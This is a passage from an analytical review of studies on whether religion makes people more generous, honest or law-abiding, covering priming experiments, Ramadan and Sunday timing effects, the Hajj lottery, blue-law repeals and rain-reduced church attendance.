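The choice of studies is another problem. Van Elk and colleagues found 14 unpublished manuscripts on religious priming that the meta-analysis had left out. Four reported clear support for priming, two found no effect, and eight had mixed results, such as an effect only among men. The meta-analysis also omitted six of their own experiments, which had found no effect. They didn't claim to know which correction was right, and argued that only large preregistered experiments could settle the question.

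### Words or an essay

Billingsley and colleagues ran two such experiments online, with about 1,500 Americans after exclusions. Some participants unscrambled the same sentences as in 2007. Others wrote for five minutes, either about God and their religion or about things they had at home.

In the first experiment, each participant had $1 to divide with another person. Those who saw neutral words gave 28 cents on average, which was selfish enough to meet Shariff and Norenzayan's objection. In the second, participants could also take up to 50 cents from the other person. The table shows the average amounts religious participants gave. A minus sign means they took more than they gave.

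| Religious participants | Neutral task | Religious task |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, scrambled sentences | 30.9 cents | 29.0 cents |
| First experiment, essay | 31.9 cents | 37.8 cents |
| Second experiment, scrambled sentences | −0.7 cents | −5.5 cents |
| Second experiment, essay | −0.9 cents | 5.3 cents |

Unscrambling sentences that contained religious words did not make religious people more generous in either experiment, and it did not affect nonreligious people. In the first experiment, the results for everyone who unscrambled sentences were roughly 6 to 16 times as likely if the religious words had no effect as if they made people more generous. Religious participants gave 7 to 9 cents more than nonreligious ones in both experiments, but the religious words did not increase that difference.

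Writing about God raised religious people's giving by about 6 cents in both experiments, but neither result was statistically significant alone. Billingsley and colleagues conclude that the two together support a small but reliable effect. "Reliable" is too strong, because the average effect is about 0.2 standard deviations, with the usual margin of error running from just below zero to about 0.4.

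The essay groups also ended up very different in size. In the first experiment, the analysis included 152 people who wrote about their belongings but only 88 who wrote about God. In the second, the figures were 148 and 103. Some people quit, and the researchers excluded those who wrote too little or guessed that the study was about religion and generosity.

Dropout could bring back the selection bias that priming was supposed to remove. If the people who gave up on the essay about God were already less generous, those who finished it would look more generous even if writing it had changed nobody.

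### The Ten Commandments in 25 laboratories

Researchers have also tested whether religious reminders make people more honest. In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely asked some students to recall the Ten Commandments and others to recall ten books they had read in high school. The students then worked on number puzzles for money, and some reported their own scores, which let them cheat. Among those who could cheat, students who had recalled the commandments claimed an average of 1.45 fewer solved puzzles than those who had recalled books.

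Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 participants. All the laboratories followed the same preregistered plan. The journal agreed to publish the results whatever they were, so publication bias couldn't affect the outcome. In the main analysis of 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, those who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved an average of 0.11 *more* puzzles than those who recalled books.

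Given the usual margin of error, recalling the commandments could have reduced the number of puzzles students claimed to have solved by at most about 0.09 in the replication, compared with 1.45 in the original. The replication is much better evidence than any meta-analysis of older studies. But Mazar and colleagues had treated the commandments as a reminder of morality in general, and many of the students in the replication were probably not religious, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on devout people.

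### God and risk

In 2015, Kupor, Laurin and Levav reported nine studies in which reminders of God made people more willing to take risks unrelated to morality. The researchers thought the reminders made people expect God to protect them.

All nine studies gave statistically significant results, which is some reason for doubt. Even if the effect were real and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it, all nine would detect it only about 13% of the time (0.8⁹). Other psychologists later preregistered their methods, repeated two of the studies with 1,104 people, and found no effect in either. When they combined their results with those of the two original studies, the data were 11 times as likely if reminders made no difference to risk-taking as if they increased it.

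### Sacred music

Religious music might work better than scrambled words as a reminder of God, because worshippers have often heard it alongside religious teaching. In an earlier study by Martin Lang and colleagues, religious music did not reduce cheating overall, but people who were more religious cheated less after hearing it.

*Replicating and extending the effects of auditory religious cues on dishonest behavior* (Nichols, Lang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea again with 408 people at universities in the United States, the Czech Republic and Japan. In each of 200 trials, participants judged which half of a screen contained more dots. They earned five cents for answering "right" and half a cent for answering "left", whether or not they were correct. The left side had more dots in 120 trials, so someone who kept answering "right" in those trials was probably cheating.

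Participants heard religious music, secular music, white noise or nothing while they played. The Americans and Czechs who heard religious music listened to Bach, while the Japanese listened to gagaku, court music associated with Shinto ceremonies.

Participants falsely chose the better-paying side in 27% of the relevant trials with religious music, 30% with secular music, 29% with white noise and 22% in silence. After adjustment for country, age and sex, religious music made no significant difference. Religiosity also didn't predict who would respond to it, so the earlier study's main finding did not replicate.

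Nichols and colleagues also looked at people who belonged to a religious organization and identified with the religion the music came from. Among participants who heard religious music, these members cheated about 26 percentage points less than the rest. Membership made little difference among those who heard other sounds or silence. Based on the study's estimates, members cheated about 15 points less with religious music than in silence, and about 23 points less than with secular music.

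Those effects are large, but membership was the last of three traits the researchers tested, after religiosity and attendance at rituals. They report that frequent attenders also responded more to religious music, but the differences from the other three conditions all fell just short of statistical significance. The result for members may also depend on few people, since most Czechs and Japanese have no religious affiliation. A new experiment with many more churchgoers could show whether the effect is real.

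If reminders work only for people who have learned their meaning, that would help explain why primes so often fail. Nichols and colleagues describe an experiment in which religious words hidden in scrambled Arabic sentences didn't make people in the Middle East more honest, although the call to prayer did. But it is easy to offer this explanation after an experiment fails. It becomes convincing only when researchers specify in advance which people should respond and then find the effect among them.

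### Asking believers to think about God

More recent experiments often don't hide the reminder. *Thinking about Karma and God reduces believers’ selfishness in anonymous dictator games* (White, Kelly and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 2,347 people, who each divided money more than once and were asked to think about God or karma. Thinking about God made believers more generous but didn't affect nonbelievers. Thinking about karma, the idea that people's good and bad deeds come back to them, made people who believed in it more generous, including some Americans with no religion.

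An experimenter can detect a small effect much more easily by having the same person choose twice than by comparing two separate groups. Some people always give half and others always give nothing, and those differences can hide a change of a few cents when the groups are compared.

Michael Pasek and colleagues took this approach beyond North America in *Thinking About God Encourages Prosociality Toward Religious Outgroups* (2023). They studied 4,753 Christians, Muslims, Hindus and Jews in the Middle East, Fiji and the United States. Thinking about God increased giving by 11%, which equaled about 4% of the money available. The increase was about the same whether or not the recipient shared the participant's religion. Kelly's six preregistered studies found the same pattern.

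These experiments are the best evidence that a reminder of God can make believers more generous. They are larger than most of the early ones, and participants from several religions responded similarly. The size of the effect is also believable. Four percent of $10 is about 40 cents, close to the 44-cent gap Ruberto found between religious and nonreligious participants, whereas the 2007 experiments found effects of $2 or more.

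The main doubt is whether believers give more because they are thinking about God or because they can tell what the experimenter expects. Someone who divides $10, is asked to think about God, and then divides another $10 can probably guess the study's purpose. Nonbelievers could guess it too, and they didn't give more, but they may not have cared whether religion looked good. A believer might give a few extra cents so that her faith doesn't look bad.

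In one way this objection matters less than it seems, because religious reminders in ordinary life are rarely subtle. A preacher who reminds a congregation that God loves a cheerful giver also makes clear what he expects. An experiment with an obvious purpose may therefore resemble ordinary reminders more closely than one with hidden words. But it can't show that believers would respond the same way if nobody else knew what they had been thinking about.

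### Reminders and prejudice

Reminders of religion could also make people treat outsiders worse. *Does Religious Priming Induce Greater Prejudice* (Snell, Zuckerman and Le, 2022) combined 44 experiments with 11,330 participants that measured negativity toward groups such as Muslims and LGBT people. The reminders increased prejudice slightly, with a correlation of .06, as weak as the link between religiosity and observed prosocial behavior.

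This seems to conflict with the finding that thinking about God makes believers more generous to people of other religions. Both could be true, because someone can disapprove of a group and still give money to one of its members. A reminder of God might also bring to mind what a person's religion teaches, which for some believers includes both helping strangers and condemning homosexuality.

It's also possible that neither effect is real. The small samples and publication bias that cast doubt on the early studies of generosity are equally a concern for studies of prejudice that used similar methods. An average effect this small could easily come from a modest number of missing null results.

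### From a few minutes to a life

The evidence gives little reason to believe that hidden religious words make people more generous, and recalling the Ten Commandments doesn't seem to make students in general more honest. It is more plausible that openly asking believers to think about God has a small effect. But the experiments that found this effect measured choices people made almost immediately, usually with money the experimenter had just given them.

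Suppose a reminder of God raises giving by 11% for ten minutes. Someone who prays five times a day would then be more generous for 50 minutes out of about 16 waking hours, or about 5% of the time. If her chances to give were spread evenly through the day, her total giving would rise by only about 0.6%. It could rise even less if she got used to the reminders.

Chances to give are not spread evenly over time, though. Churches often pass the collection plate during a service, when people have just been singing and praying. A brief effect could matter much more if it came when someone was deciding whether to give, or if it led her to set up a monthly donation that continued long after the effect had faded.

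Priming experiments could also miss most of religion's effect on behavior, because they compare believers who have just been reminded of God with believers who haven't. Any effect that is always present appears equally in both groups. A man who decided years ago to give away a tenth of his income doesn't need a reminder to keep doing it, and a devout woman may already have God in mind when she enters the laboratory. Both might behave the same with or without a prime, even if their religion had made them far more generous.

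## Does behavior change with the hour of prayer and the day of worship?

Outside the laboratory, believers get reminders of God at fixed times. Churches hold services on Sundays, mosques call people to prayer five times a day, and Ramadan comes once every lunar year. If religious commitment affected behavior equally at all times, a churchgoer would be about as generous on Thursday as on Sunday.

Comparing religious times with ordinary ones also helps address selection bias, because a person's temperament and upbringing don't change between Sunday and Monday. But most of these studies compare some believers at a religious time with different believers at an ordinary time.

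### Charity auctions on Sundays

For *(When) are religious people nicer?*, Malhotra (2010) worked with an American company that runs online charity auctions and emails bidders when a rival outbids them. For eight weeks, the company alternated two versions of this email from day to day. In one, it asked people to keep supporting the charity. In the other, it told them the competition was heating up and asked if they were up for the challenge. Six weeks later, it surveyed the bidders about how often they attended worship and on which day.

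The analysis covered 812 occasions on which a rival had outbid someone. It left out auctions for religious causes and people who worshipped on days other than Sunday.

| Bid again after the charity message | Sundays | Other days |
|---|---|---|
| Regular worshippers | 40% | 25% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 27% |

Regular worshippers were more than three times as likely as other bidders to respond to the appeal on Sundays, and about equally likely on other days. But half of the Sunday gap arose because other bidders responded less than usual. Malhotra notes that Sunday was the company's quietest day, so worshippers may have avoided a general drop in activity as well as responding to the appeal.

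Duhaime (2015) objects in *Is the call to prayer a call to cooperate?* that Christians may just spend more time relaxing with their families on Sundays. But if free time were the reason, worshippers should also have responded more to the competitive message on Sundays, and they didn't.

The small sample is a more serious problem. Only 5.56% of bidders answered the survey. If the 812 occasions were spread evenly across the week and between the two messages, only about 58 involved the charity message on a Sunday (812 ÷ 2 ÷ 7), and the real number was probably lower because Sundays were quiet. With 58 occasions, split equally between worshippers and others, the true gap could be from about 7 to 49 percentage points.

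The result for other days is also imprecise. Under the same assumptions, worshippers could have been up to 7 points more likely than others to respond on those days without the study detecting it. A 7-point difference would be about as large as the small gap between more and less religious people in experiments generally. Malhotra's data therefore fit a Sunday effect, but they don't show that worshippers are no more generous than others for the rest of the week.

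### Does the Sunday dip reduce the weekly total?

People can also respond to a holy day by postponing a purchase. Edelman obtained subscription records from a large seller of adult websites. In areas where more people regularly attended services, a smaller share of subscriptions began on Sundays, but the overall subscription rate was about the same as elsewhere.

The Sunday dip was small. A 1% rise in regular attendance went with a 0.10% fall in Sunday's share of purchases. Even if both figures are percentage points, which would make the effect larger, people in an area with 10 points more regular attenders would make about 13% of their purchases on Sundays, compared with 14% if purchases were spread evenly over the week.

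Edelman concludes that churchgoers move their purchases to other days. That is the simplest explanation for a lower Sunday share and an unchanged total, but the data are for areas, not individuals, so they can't show whether any particular churchgoer waited until Monday. The data also record when people paid, which may not be when they watched. Subscriptions typically gave a month of unlimited access, so someone who signed up on Saturday could watch on Sunday without making a purchase that day.

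If people did shift their pornography purchases from Sunday to other days, they still bought the same amount overall. A study that looked only at Sundays would then have overstated religion's effect.

### Shopkeepers in Marrakesh

The Muslim call to prayer lasts only a few minutes, which makes it possible to compare much shorter periods. Duhaime offered 63 shopkeepers in the markets of Marrakesh, Morocco, a choice between three options:

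- 20 dirhams (a little over $2) for themselves and nothing for charity
- 10 dirhams for themselves and 30 for charity
- Nothing for themselves and 60 dirhams for charity

All 17 shopkeepers who chose while they could hear the call to prayer picked the 60-dirham donation over money for themselves. Of the other 46, only 27 (59%) did. If the call made no difference, a difference this large would happen by chance about once in 1,500 tries.

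The effect seems to have been brief. Fewer than half of the 12 men who chose in the 20 minutes after a call ended picked the largest donation, a lower share than among men who chose later. But 12 people are too few to show how quickly the effect faded, especially as only two chose in the first ten minutes.

The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, but other explanations are possible. Duhaime could not assign shopkeepers to hear the call, and some of the most devout may have left for the mosque when it began. The experimenter could also hear the call and may have unintentionally behaved differently. Shopkeepers may also have been embarrassed to refuse charity in front of a stranger during the call. Having other people nearby made no detectable difference, but the experimenter was always there.

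### Other people's temples

Religious places can work as reminders too. In a field experiment in Mauritius, where several religions are common, people cooperated more in a religious setting (Xygalatas, 2012, *Effects of religious setting on cooperative behavior*). The effect did not depend on how religious people were.

In a later experiment there, people donated more in religious settings, including those of other religions (Xygalatas, Kundtová Klocová and colleagues, 2016, *Location, Location, Location*). This time the effect varied with religiosity, so it is unclear whether religious settings mainly affect people who are already committed.

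The result for other religions' settings complicates the idea that religious places remind believers of their own commitment. A Hindu who gives more near a church may be thinking about God in general, or may associate any place of worship with good behavior.

### Generosity before and after sunset

During Ramadan, Muslims fast during the day and eat after sunset. In *The Religious Observance Of Ramadan And Prosocial Behavior*, Haruvy, Ioannou and Golshirazi (2017) compared men's giving at these different hours at a factory in Iran. Each man received ten banknotes, worth a little over $3 altogether, and could leave any number of them for a stranger outside the factory. One session took place in the early afternoon during Ramadan, another on a night of Ramadan after the evening meal, and a third in the early afternoon about seven months later.

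| Workers | Number | Average share given away |
|---|---|---|
| Ramadan, observing the fast, afternoon | 52 | 64% |
| Ramadan, observing the fast, after the evening meal | 47 | 46% |
| Ramadan, not observing the fast, afternoon | 25 | 42% |
| Ramadan, not observing the fast, night | 33 | 39% |
| Outside Ramadan, nothing to eat or drink for seven hours | 28 | 31% |
| Outside Ramadan, ate or drank recently | 47 | 45% |

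Men in the middle of their fast were the most generous. Hunger alone can't explain this, because outside Ramadan, men who hadn't eaten gave less than men who had. The time of day can't easily explain it either, since men who weren't observing the fast gave similar amounts in the afternoon and at night.

The month alone didn't seem to matter either. After their evening meal, men who observed the fast gave about as much as men who had eaten on an ordinary day. Those who fasted gave more only during the fast, although they professed the same religion after sunset.

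The gap of 17 percentage points is about four times the effect Pasek and colleagues found when they asked believers to think about God. A fast might well be a stronger reminder of God than a moment's thought. But there was only one afternoon session and one night session, with workers from different shifts. If the believers on the day shift happened to be more generous, the fast's effect would look larger than it was.

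Fasting doesn't seem to improve every kind of conduct. In *Fasting and Honesty*, Rabie (2024) tested the same people in Egypt before and during Ramadan. Fasting alone did not affect whether they told the truth, but it made them less honest when they also had to do something that required effort. Tired and hungry people may find it harder to resist a profitable lie.

Ramadan may also affect decisions at work. SBS, an Australian broadcaster, describes a study of roughly half a million criminal cases in India and Pakistan over 50 years. Muslim judges acquitted more defendants during Ramadan, while non-Muslim judges did not. Mercy is an important theme of the month, so the judges may have been following their religion more closely. But more acquittals don't necessarily mean better judging, since some of the people acquitted may have been guilty.

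### Crime during Ramadan

Tirgil, Acar and Direkçi's *Religious Observance and Criminal Behavior* (2026) uses daily records from prosecutors in all 81 provinces of Turkey between 2010 and 2023. During Ramadan, homicides fell by about 20%, robberies by 12%, thefts by 5%, assaults by 4% and recorded traffic offenses by 48%. Drug use did not change significantly, perhaps because people with addictions struggle to stop for a month. The abstract gives larger falls for homicide (23%) and traffic offenses (65%), so the exact sizes are uncertain.

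Crime fell most at the start of Ramadan, then gradually rose. It dropped again around Laylat al-Qadr, the night when Muslims commemorate the first revelation of the Quran. In the 23 days after Ramadan, total crime was no longer significantly below its usual level.

Tirgil and colleagues attribute the fall in crime to changes in belief and attitude. They argue that exhaustion can't be the main cause, because it should build up during the month, but the effect shrank. This is a good point. They also reject the explanation that people are too busy with evening meals and guests to commit crimes, because crime fell even more during the Ramadans of 2020 and 2021, when COVID-19 restrictions prevented gatherings. This argument is weaker, because the restrictions also kept potential criminals and victims at home, which could have reduced crime regardless of religion.

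In a mostly Muslim country, Ramadan also changes what police, shops and restaurants do. Police who are fasting might stop fewer drivers. Tirgil and colleagues cite a study by Gulek in which fasting during peak traffic raised accident risk in Turkey by 25%. The fall in recorded traffic offenses therefore may not mean that people drove more safely.

Switzerland is a better place to study the effect of Ramadan, because most police officers and shopkeepers there don't observe it. Birkholz and Gomtsyan (2023) studied every offense that Swiss police registered between 2009 and 2020. In *Immigrant religious practices and criminality*, they report that offenses by immigrants from Muslim countries fell by 11% during the month. The fall began in the weeks before Ramadan, when many Muslims prepare for it, and also occurred during the 2020 lockdown, according to *Fewer Crimes Due to Religious Fasting*,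 a summary from ZEW, the German institute where Birkholz works.

The early start is hard to explain by hunger or evening meals, but it fits the view that people think more about their religion as Ramadan approaches. The 11% is an average for people born in Muslim countries, some of whom don't fast or aren't religious, so the effect on observant Muslims could be larger.

### The days between

These results could mean that religious commitment affects conduct only when something brings it to mind. If so, believers would behave like everyone else on ordinary days, and missing a service would affect their behavior only for the next few hours or days.

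Another reading is that regular rituals sustain religious commitment. A weekly service might work like regular exercise, whose benefits build up slowly and last for a while after someone stops. Believers would then differ from other people on ordinary days too. Missing one service would have little effect, but someone who stopped going would gradually change over months or years.

The results from the auctions, the Marrakesh shopkeepers and the Iranian factory fit the first reading better, since the effects seemed to disappear within hours or days. The return of crime in Turkey after Ramadan also fits it better. But like the priming experiments, these studies would miss any effect that is always present. If observing Ramadan made a man less likely to steal all year round, comparing Ramadan with other months wouldn't reveal it.

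To find a lasting effect, researchers need to compare people whose rituals differ. *Does Religion Affect Economic Growth and Happiness?* (Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2015) uses the length of the daily Ramadan fast, which depends on a country's latitude and the season. Muslims in Turkey must fast longer each day than Muslims in Bangladesh when Ramadan falls in the northern summer, and for less time when it falls in winter.

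Longer Ramadan fasts slowed economic growth in Muslim countries but not in others. At the extremes of Ramadan's cycle through the seasons, the daily fast differed by 1.4 hours between Turkey and Bangladesh, enough to change the difference in their growth rates by about 1 percentage point. Muslims were also happier after Ramadans with longer fasts, and less likely to say that work was more important than religion or leisure. Most of them answered the survey outside Ramadan, which suggests that a demanding ritual can change people's priorities even after it ends.

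After longer fasts, people whose age, education and other characteristics predicted weak religious commitment went to the mosque less often, while those predicted to be more committed went as often as before or more often. A ritual may therefore sustain commitment in some people and drive others away.

Research that Tirgil and colleagues summarize also points to lasting effects. Aksoy and Gambetta found that longer fasts in Turkey increased participation in religious education and support for religious political movements. Hodler, Raschky and Strittmatter found that longer fasts in mostly Muslim countries reduced the number of terrorist attacks over the following year.

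None of this shows that fasting makes people kinder or more honest in an ordinary week. Campante and Yanagizawa-Drott measured economic growth, attitudes and attendance, and found that longer fasts made Muslims less likely to say that most people can be trusted.

The first reading also can't explain all religious conduct. California's Latter-day Saint high priests would not have had such low rates of lung cancer if they had avoided tobacco only on Sundays. This doesn't prove that weekly worship kept them from smoking, since a man who has never smoked may need no reminder. A reminder may matter more when someone unexpectedly asks for money, because each request requires a new decision.

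Both readings could be true if a service produces a short burst of generosity and also helps sustain a commitment that lasts all week. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to follow the same people for months after something kept them from worship. Economists have made a start by studying crime after rainy Sundays, when fewer people go to church.

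## Does religion cause the difference, or do different people become religious?

Religiosity correlates only weakly with generosity and honesty, and preexisting differences between more and less religious people could explain all of the correlation. Such differences explained most of the gap between teenagers who took abstinence pledges and those who didn't. Comparing otherwise similar people reduces this problem, but better evidence comes from cases where chance decided who became more religious, or who got to church that week.

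Three economists have reported a genuine experiment on what religion causes. Twenty years earlier, in 1998, the economist Laurence Iannaccone wrote that only such an experiment could show this, and that it was probably unattainable.

### A religion course in the Philippines

For *Randomizing Religion*, Bryan, Choi and Karlan (2018) worked with International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant charity that runs a course for very poor families in the Philippines. The course has 15 weekly meetings, each with half an hour on religion, half an hour on health and half an hour on earning a living. A local pastor leads the religious part, teaching that faith rather than good works saves people, but that they should do good works out of gratitude. The pastor also tells participants to treat their daily work as sacred, save money and stop wasting it on gambling and drink.

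Each of 160 pastors chose two communities at least ten kilometers apart and listed the poorest households in both. The economists then randomly assigned each community to get the full course, only the religious lessons, only the health and livelihood lessons, or nothing. About six months after the course ended, surveyors from a separate organization interviewed the families. The main analysis covered 6,276 households.

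The religious lessons raised most measures of religiosity by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. They also raised household income by 9.2%, or just under $9 a month. Families did not report working longer hours, eating better or being more satisfied with life. Compared with families who had no religious lessons, they ranked themselves slightly lower on a scale from the poorest to the best-off people in their community.

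The extra income is puzzling because it didn't show up in the spending or possessions that the survey measured. Church donations can't explain where it went, since a typical congregation of about 25 adults gave its pastor a total of 570 pesos a month, while the average household's income had risen by 386 pesos. Participants described themselves as more persevering, so they may have worked harder in the same number of hours. But the health and livelihood lessons may also have raised income slightly, and the difference between their effect and that of the religious lessons could be due to chance. Some of the gain may therefore have come from joining a weekly class, whatever it taught.

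The religious lessons had little visible effect on how people treated others or how often they worshipped. Compared with families who didn't get the lessons, families who did barely changed how many meals they gave away, and there was no detectable difference in trust or participation in community activities. People without the lessons said they went to services about 39.5 times a year. Those with the lessons said they went about once more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

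Some of the survey questions let people answer without revealing whether a sensitive statement was true for them. Surveyors read half of the participants a list of harmless statements, and read the other half the same list with one sensitive statement added. Participants said only how many of the statements were true for them. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

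When people were asked this way, the share who had read or listened to the Bible in the past week was 22 percentage points lower than when they answered directly. This suggests that many people exaggerated their religious practice, though the method can give unstable results. People who had the religious lessons exaggerated about as much as people who didn't, so exaggeration probably doesn't explain the rise in religiosity.

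Reports of physical abuse at home, compared the same way, were about 7 percentage points higher with the religious lessons, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. Bryan and colleagues suggest that the lessons could have increased abuse or made people more likely to recognize it as abuse.

Thirty months after the course, people who had taken the religious lessons were no more religious than the rest. They were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call themselves Catholic, so the lessons seem to have had a longer effect on some people's affiliation than on the strength of their commitment. Across all the communities, the gain in income had also disappeared.

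The trial shows how a simple comparison can mislead. Among families who didn't get the religious lessons, the more religious ones had lower incomes. A survey would have suggested that religion made people poorer, but in the experiment it made them a little richer for a while. Poorer people may have been more drawn to religion. In research on generosity, selection usually makes religion look better than it is, but here it made religion look worse.

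Almost everyone in the trial was already religious, with only about 2% calling themselves "not religious at all", so the experiment tested what happens when religious people become slightly more religious for a few months. It can't show the effect of growing up in a religion or converting from no religion.

### A lottery for Mecca

More Pakistanis want to make the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, than Saudi Arabia has room for, and Pakistan's government allocates most of its visas by lottery. For *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj*, Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer (2009) surveyed 1,600 Sunni applicants five to eight months after the pilgrimage of January 2006. Everyone surveyed had applied to go, so the winners and losers should have been alike on average before the draw.

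Some winners may stay at home, and some losers may find another way to go, so comparing pilgrims with everyone else would reintroduce selection. The economists instead used the lottery result as a statistical instrument, a chance event that changes whether people do something.

Suppose that 95 of every 100 winners go to Mecca, compared with 15 of every 100 losers, and that 48 of those winners and 40 of those losers later pray regularly in a mosque. For every 100 people, winning sends 80 more to Mecca and leads 8 more to pray regularly in a mosque. If winning affects prayer only by sending people to Mecca, the pilgrimage must have changed the habits of 8 of the 80 people who went because they won, or 10%.

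In the survey, the Hajj made people 26% more likely to pray regularly in a mosque and almost doubled the share who fasted when they didn't have to. It also made them less likely to follow some local customs, such as wearing amulets. Pilgrims were 22% more likely to say that people of different religions are equal, and 17% more likely to say it is wrong to physically punish someone who has dishonored the family. They also became more supportive of educating girls, but were no more likely to question Islamic rules that give women a smaller inheritance.

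All of these results are self-reported, and Clingingsmith and colleagues note that further work would have to show how the Hajj affects what pilgrims do. Someone who has just returned from Mecca may feel obliged to say that he prays at the mosque, but it is harder to see why he would feel obliged to praise other religions. Losing the lottery could also have disappointed some applicants enough that they prayed less, which would make the pilgrimage's effect on prayer look larger than it was.

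Even if the Hajj did make people more tolerant, its religious content may not have been the reason. Most pilgrims in the survey spent about 40 days in Mecca and Medina, and close to two-thirds often interacted with people from other countries. Some of the gains in tolerance tended to be larger among pilgrims in small groups, who were more likely to meet strangers. The pilgrims did not gain formal religious knowledge. A long trip abroad for another purpose might have changed some of the same attitudes.

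### When the shops opened on Sundays

Most American states once had blue laws, which banned ordinary shopping on Sundays. Some of the bans were very odd, such as one in Arkansas that let a shop sell film and flashbulbs on a Sunday but not a camera. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld such laws in general but left room to challenge the more arbitrary ones, and most states repealed theirs over the following decades. Churchgoers then had other things they could do on a Sunday morning, including paid work.

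Gruber and Hungerman (2006), in *The Church vs. the Mall*, used the repeals as a natural experiment. They compared the change in each state that repealed its law with the change over the same years in states that kept theirs the same. For example, if weekly attendance fell by 6 percentage points in the repeal states and by 2 in the others, they would attribute the difference of 4 points to repeal. This comparison removes the effects of permanent differences between states and of any national trend.

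The attendance data came from 11,720 Catholics and Protestants in the General Social Survey between 1973 and 1998, when 10 of the 16 states studied changed their laws. After repeal, the share attending weekly fell by 3.5 percentage points, or about 15%. Hungerman told Christianity Today that people weren't quitting entirely (*Blue Law Special*, 2006). The share who never went did not change, but more people went only once or a few times a year.

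The comparison assumes that attendance would have changed in the same way in both groups of states if no law had changed. This would be false if states repealed their laws because people were already losing interest in church. But Gruber and Hungerman found no sign that attendance fell in the two years before repeal, and people did not drop out of clubs and other groups unconnected with a church. Neither check rules out a sudden loss of interest in religion in the same year as repeal.

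Church spending also fell after repeal, by 6.3% per member in four large Protestant denominations. This figure comes from the denominations' own accounts, so donors couldn't exaggerate it. In a household survey, religious giving fell by about $110 a year, a quarter of the average. However, only three states in that survey changed their laws, and the fall was not statistically significant under the stricter of two tests.

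In the same household survey, gifts to other causes rose by about $47, so some of the money that churches lost may have gone to other charities. If both figures are right, total giving fell by about $63. Going to church less often seems to reduce what people give to their church more than it reduces what they give overall.

Bryan and colleagues mention another natural experiment on giving, in which Nicolas Bottan and Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied the drop in Catholic participation after clergy abuse scandals. Their results suggest that participation increases charitable giving. But a scandal may also make people trust any charity less with their money, even if they still go to Mass every week.

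### Did churchgoers drink more after repeal?

To study drinking and drugs, Gruber and Hungerman used a survey that had followed young Americans since 1979, when they were 14 to 21. It had asked about churchgoing at the start, before many of the states changed their laws. That let the economists compare churchgoers with non-churchgoers in the same state and year, which would cancel out anything that affected both groups equally, such as a local recession.

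After repeal, heavy drinking (six or more drinks at one sitting in the past month) rose by 5.5 percentage points among churchgoers relative to non-churchgoers. On average, 32% of churchgoers and 40% of non-churchgoers drank heavily, so a rise this large would close more than half the gap. Marijuana and cocaine use also rose among churchgoers relative to non-churchgoers.

The 5.5-point figure is the difference between the change in heavy drinking among churchgoers and the change among other young people. For everyone together, heavy drinking rose by only 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. About 80% of the young people counted as churchgoers, because the survey included anyone who had attended at all in the past year. For both results to hold, heavy drinking must have risen by roughly 2.6 points among churchgoers and fallen by about 2.9 points among the rest (0.8 × 2.6 − 0.2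 × 2.9 = 1.5).

Opening the shops is unlikely to have made non-churchgoers drink less. If something else was reducing drinking in those states, 5.5 points could be the right estimate of the effect on churchgoers. Otherwise, the effect was probably closer to 2.6 points.

The cocaine result is harder to believe because the estimate is so large. Use rose by 3.6 points among churchgoers relative to the others, although the average gap between the groups was only 1.4 points (1.6% against 3%). The economist David Laband, who wrote a history of blue laws, accepted the findings on attendance but doubted those on alcohol and drugs. "Some of it does not add up to me," he told Liberty Magazine, noting that drugs were still illegal after repeal. That is a weaker reason for doubt than the size of the estimate, since people who stop going to church might become more willing to break the law.

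To attribute the extra drinking to missed services, one also has to assume that repeal did not affect churchgoers' drinking in any other way. New Sunday jobs could have given them more money and different friends, but the young people in the survey did not work more hours after repeal. States may also have relaxed their limits on Sunday alcohol sales around the same time. Gruber and Hungerman could not include those limits in their analysis because states usually changed them in many small steps.

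Self-reports can also mislead. Someone who has drifted away from church may become more willing to admit to drinking, even if he drinks as much as before.

### Rain at service time

Police records avoid that last problem. *Sinning in the Rain* (Moreno-Medina, 2023) studied crime in American counties from 1980 to 2016, using rain as an instrument for church attendance. Most services take place between 9 a.m. and 1 p.m. on Sunday, and rain during those hours cuts attendance by 17%, according to Moreno-Medina's employer, the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA, 2022). A county with unusually many wet Sunday mornings in a year therefore loses some churchgoing by chance.

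In years with one more such Sunday, counties recorded more drug, alcohol and white-collar crime, but there was no detectable effect on violent or property crime. In Turkey, by contrast, homicides and robberies fell during Ramadan, though a month of fasting is a much larger change than one missed service.

The method works only if rain at service time affects crime solely by keeping people from church. But rain might also lead people to spend the day drinking indoors, or change where the police patrol, which strongly affects how many drug offenses they record. Focusing on rain during service hours helps, because rain on a Sunday evening should have many of the same side effects without keeping anyone from a morning service. Moreno-Medina also found that the effects came mainly from more religious counties. If rain affected crime for reasons unrelated to church, it should have done so in less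 religious counties too.

One reason for caution is that the change in churchgoing is small. A 17% drop on one Sunday in 52 reduces a county's attendance for the year by about a third of 1%. If yearly crime rises detectably after such a small drop, either attendance has a strong effect on the people who stay home in the rain, or rain also affects crime in some other way. Those people are probably not the most devout, but their behavior might depend the most on going.

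The yearly totals also can't show how long the effect lasts. The extra offenses might have happened that same Sunday, or weeks later among people who had got out of the habit of going.

### Following the same people in Britain

Few studies of religion can use lotteries or downpours, and most long-term evidence comes from panels, which are surveys that interview the same people repeatedly. Researchers can compare a woman's behavior in years when she often goes to church with her behavior in years when she seldom does. If she has always been kind, her kindness can't explain a difference between those years.

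Aksoy and Wiertz (2024), in *The impact of religious involvement on trust, volunteering, and perceived cooperativeness*, used two British panels that followed about 26,000 people from 1991 to 2009 and about 80,000 from 2009 to 2021. Their method also allows for the possibility that behavior affects attendance, as when a volunteer makes friends at a church and then starts going to services. On average, attending more often made people more trusting, more likely to volunteer and more cooperative in the eyes of others.

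The effects of attendance varied by tradition. They were mostly positive among Anglicans and other Protestants, but weaker and mostly not statistically significant among Catholics, Hindus and people with no religion. Among Muslims, attending more often lowered perceived cooperativeness. This was a negative result for one outcome among several, and it doesn't show that mosques make people uncooperative. Aksoy and Wiertz allowed for the ethnicity of both respondents and interviewers, but people may still judge a devout Muslim more harshly than a devout Anglican.

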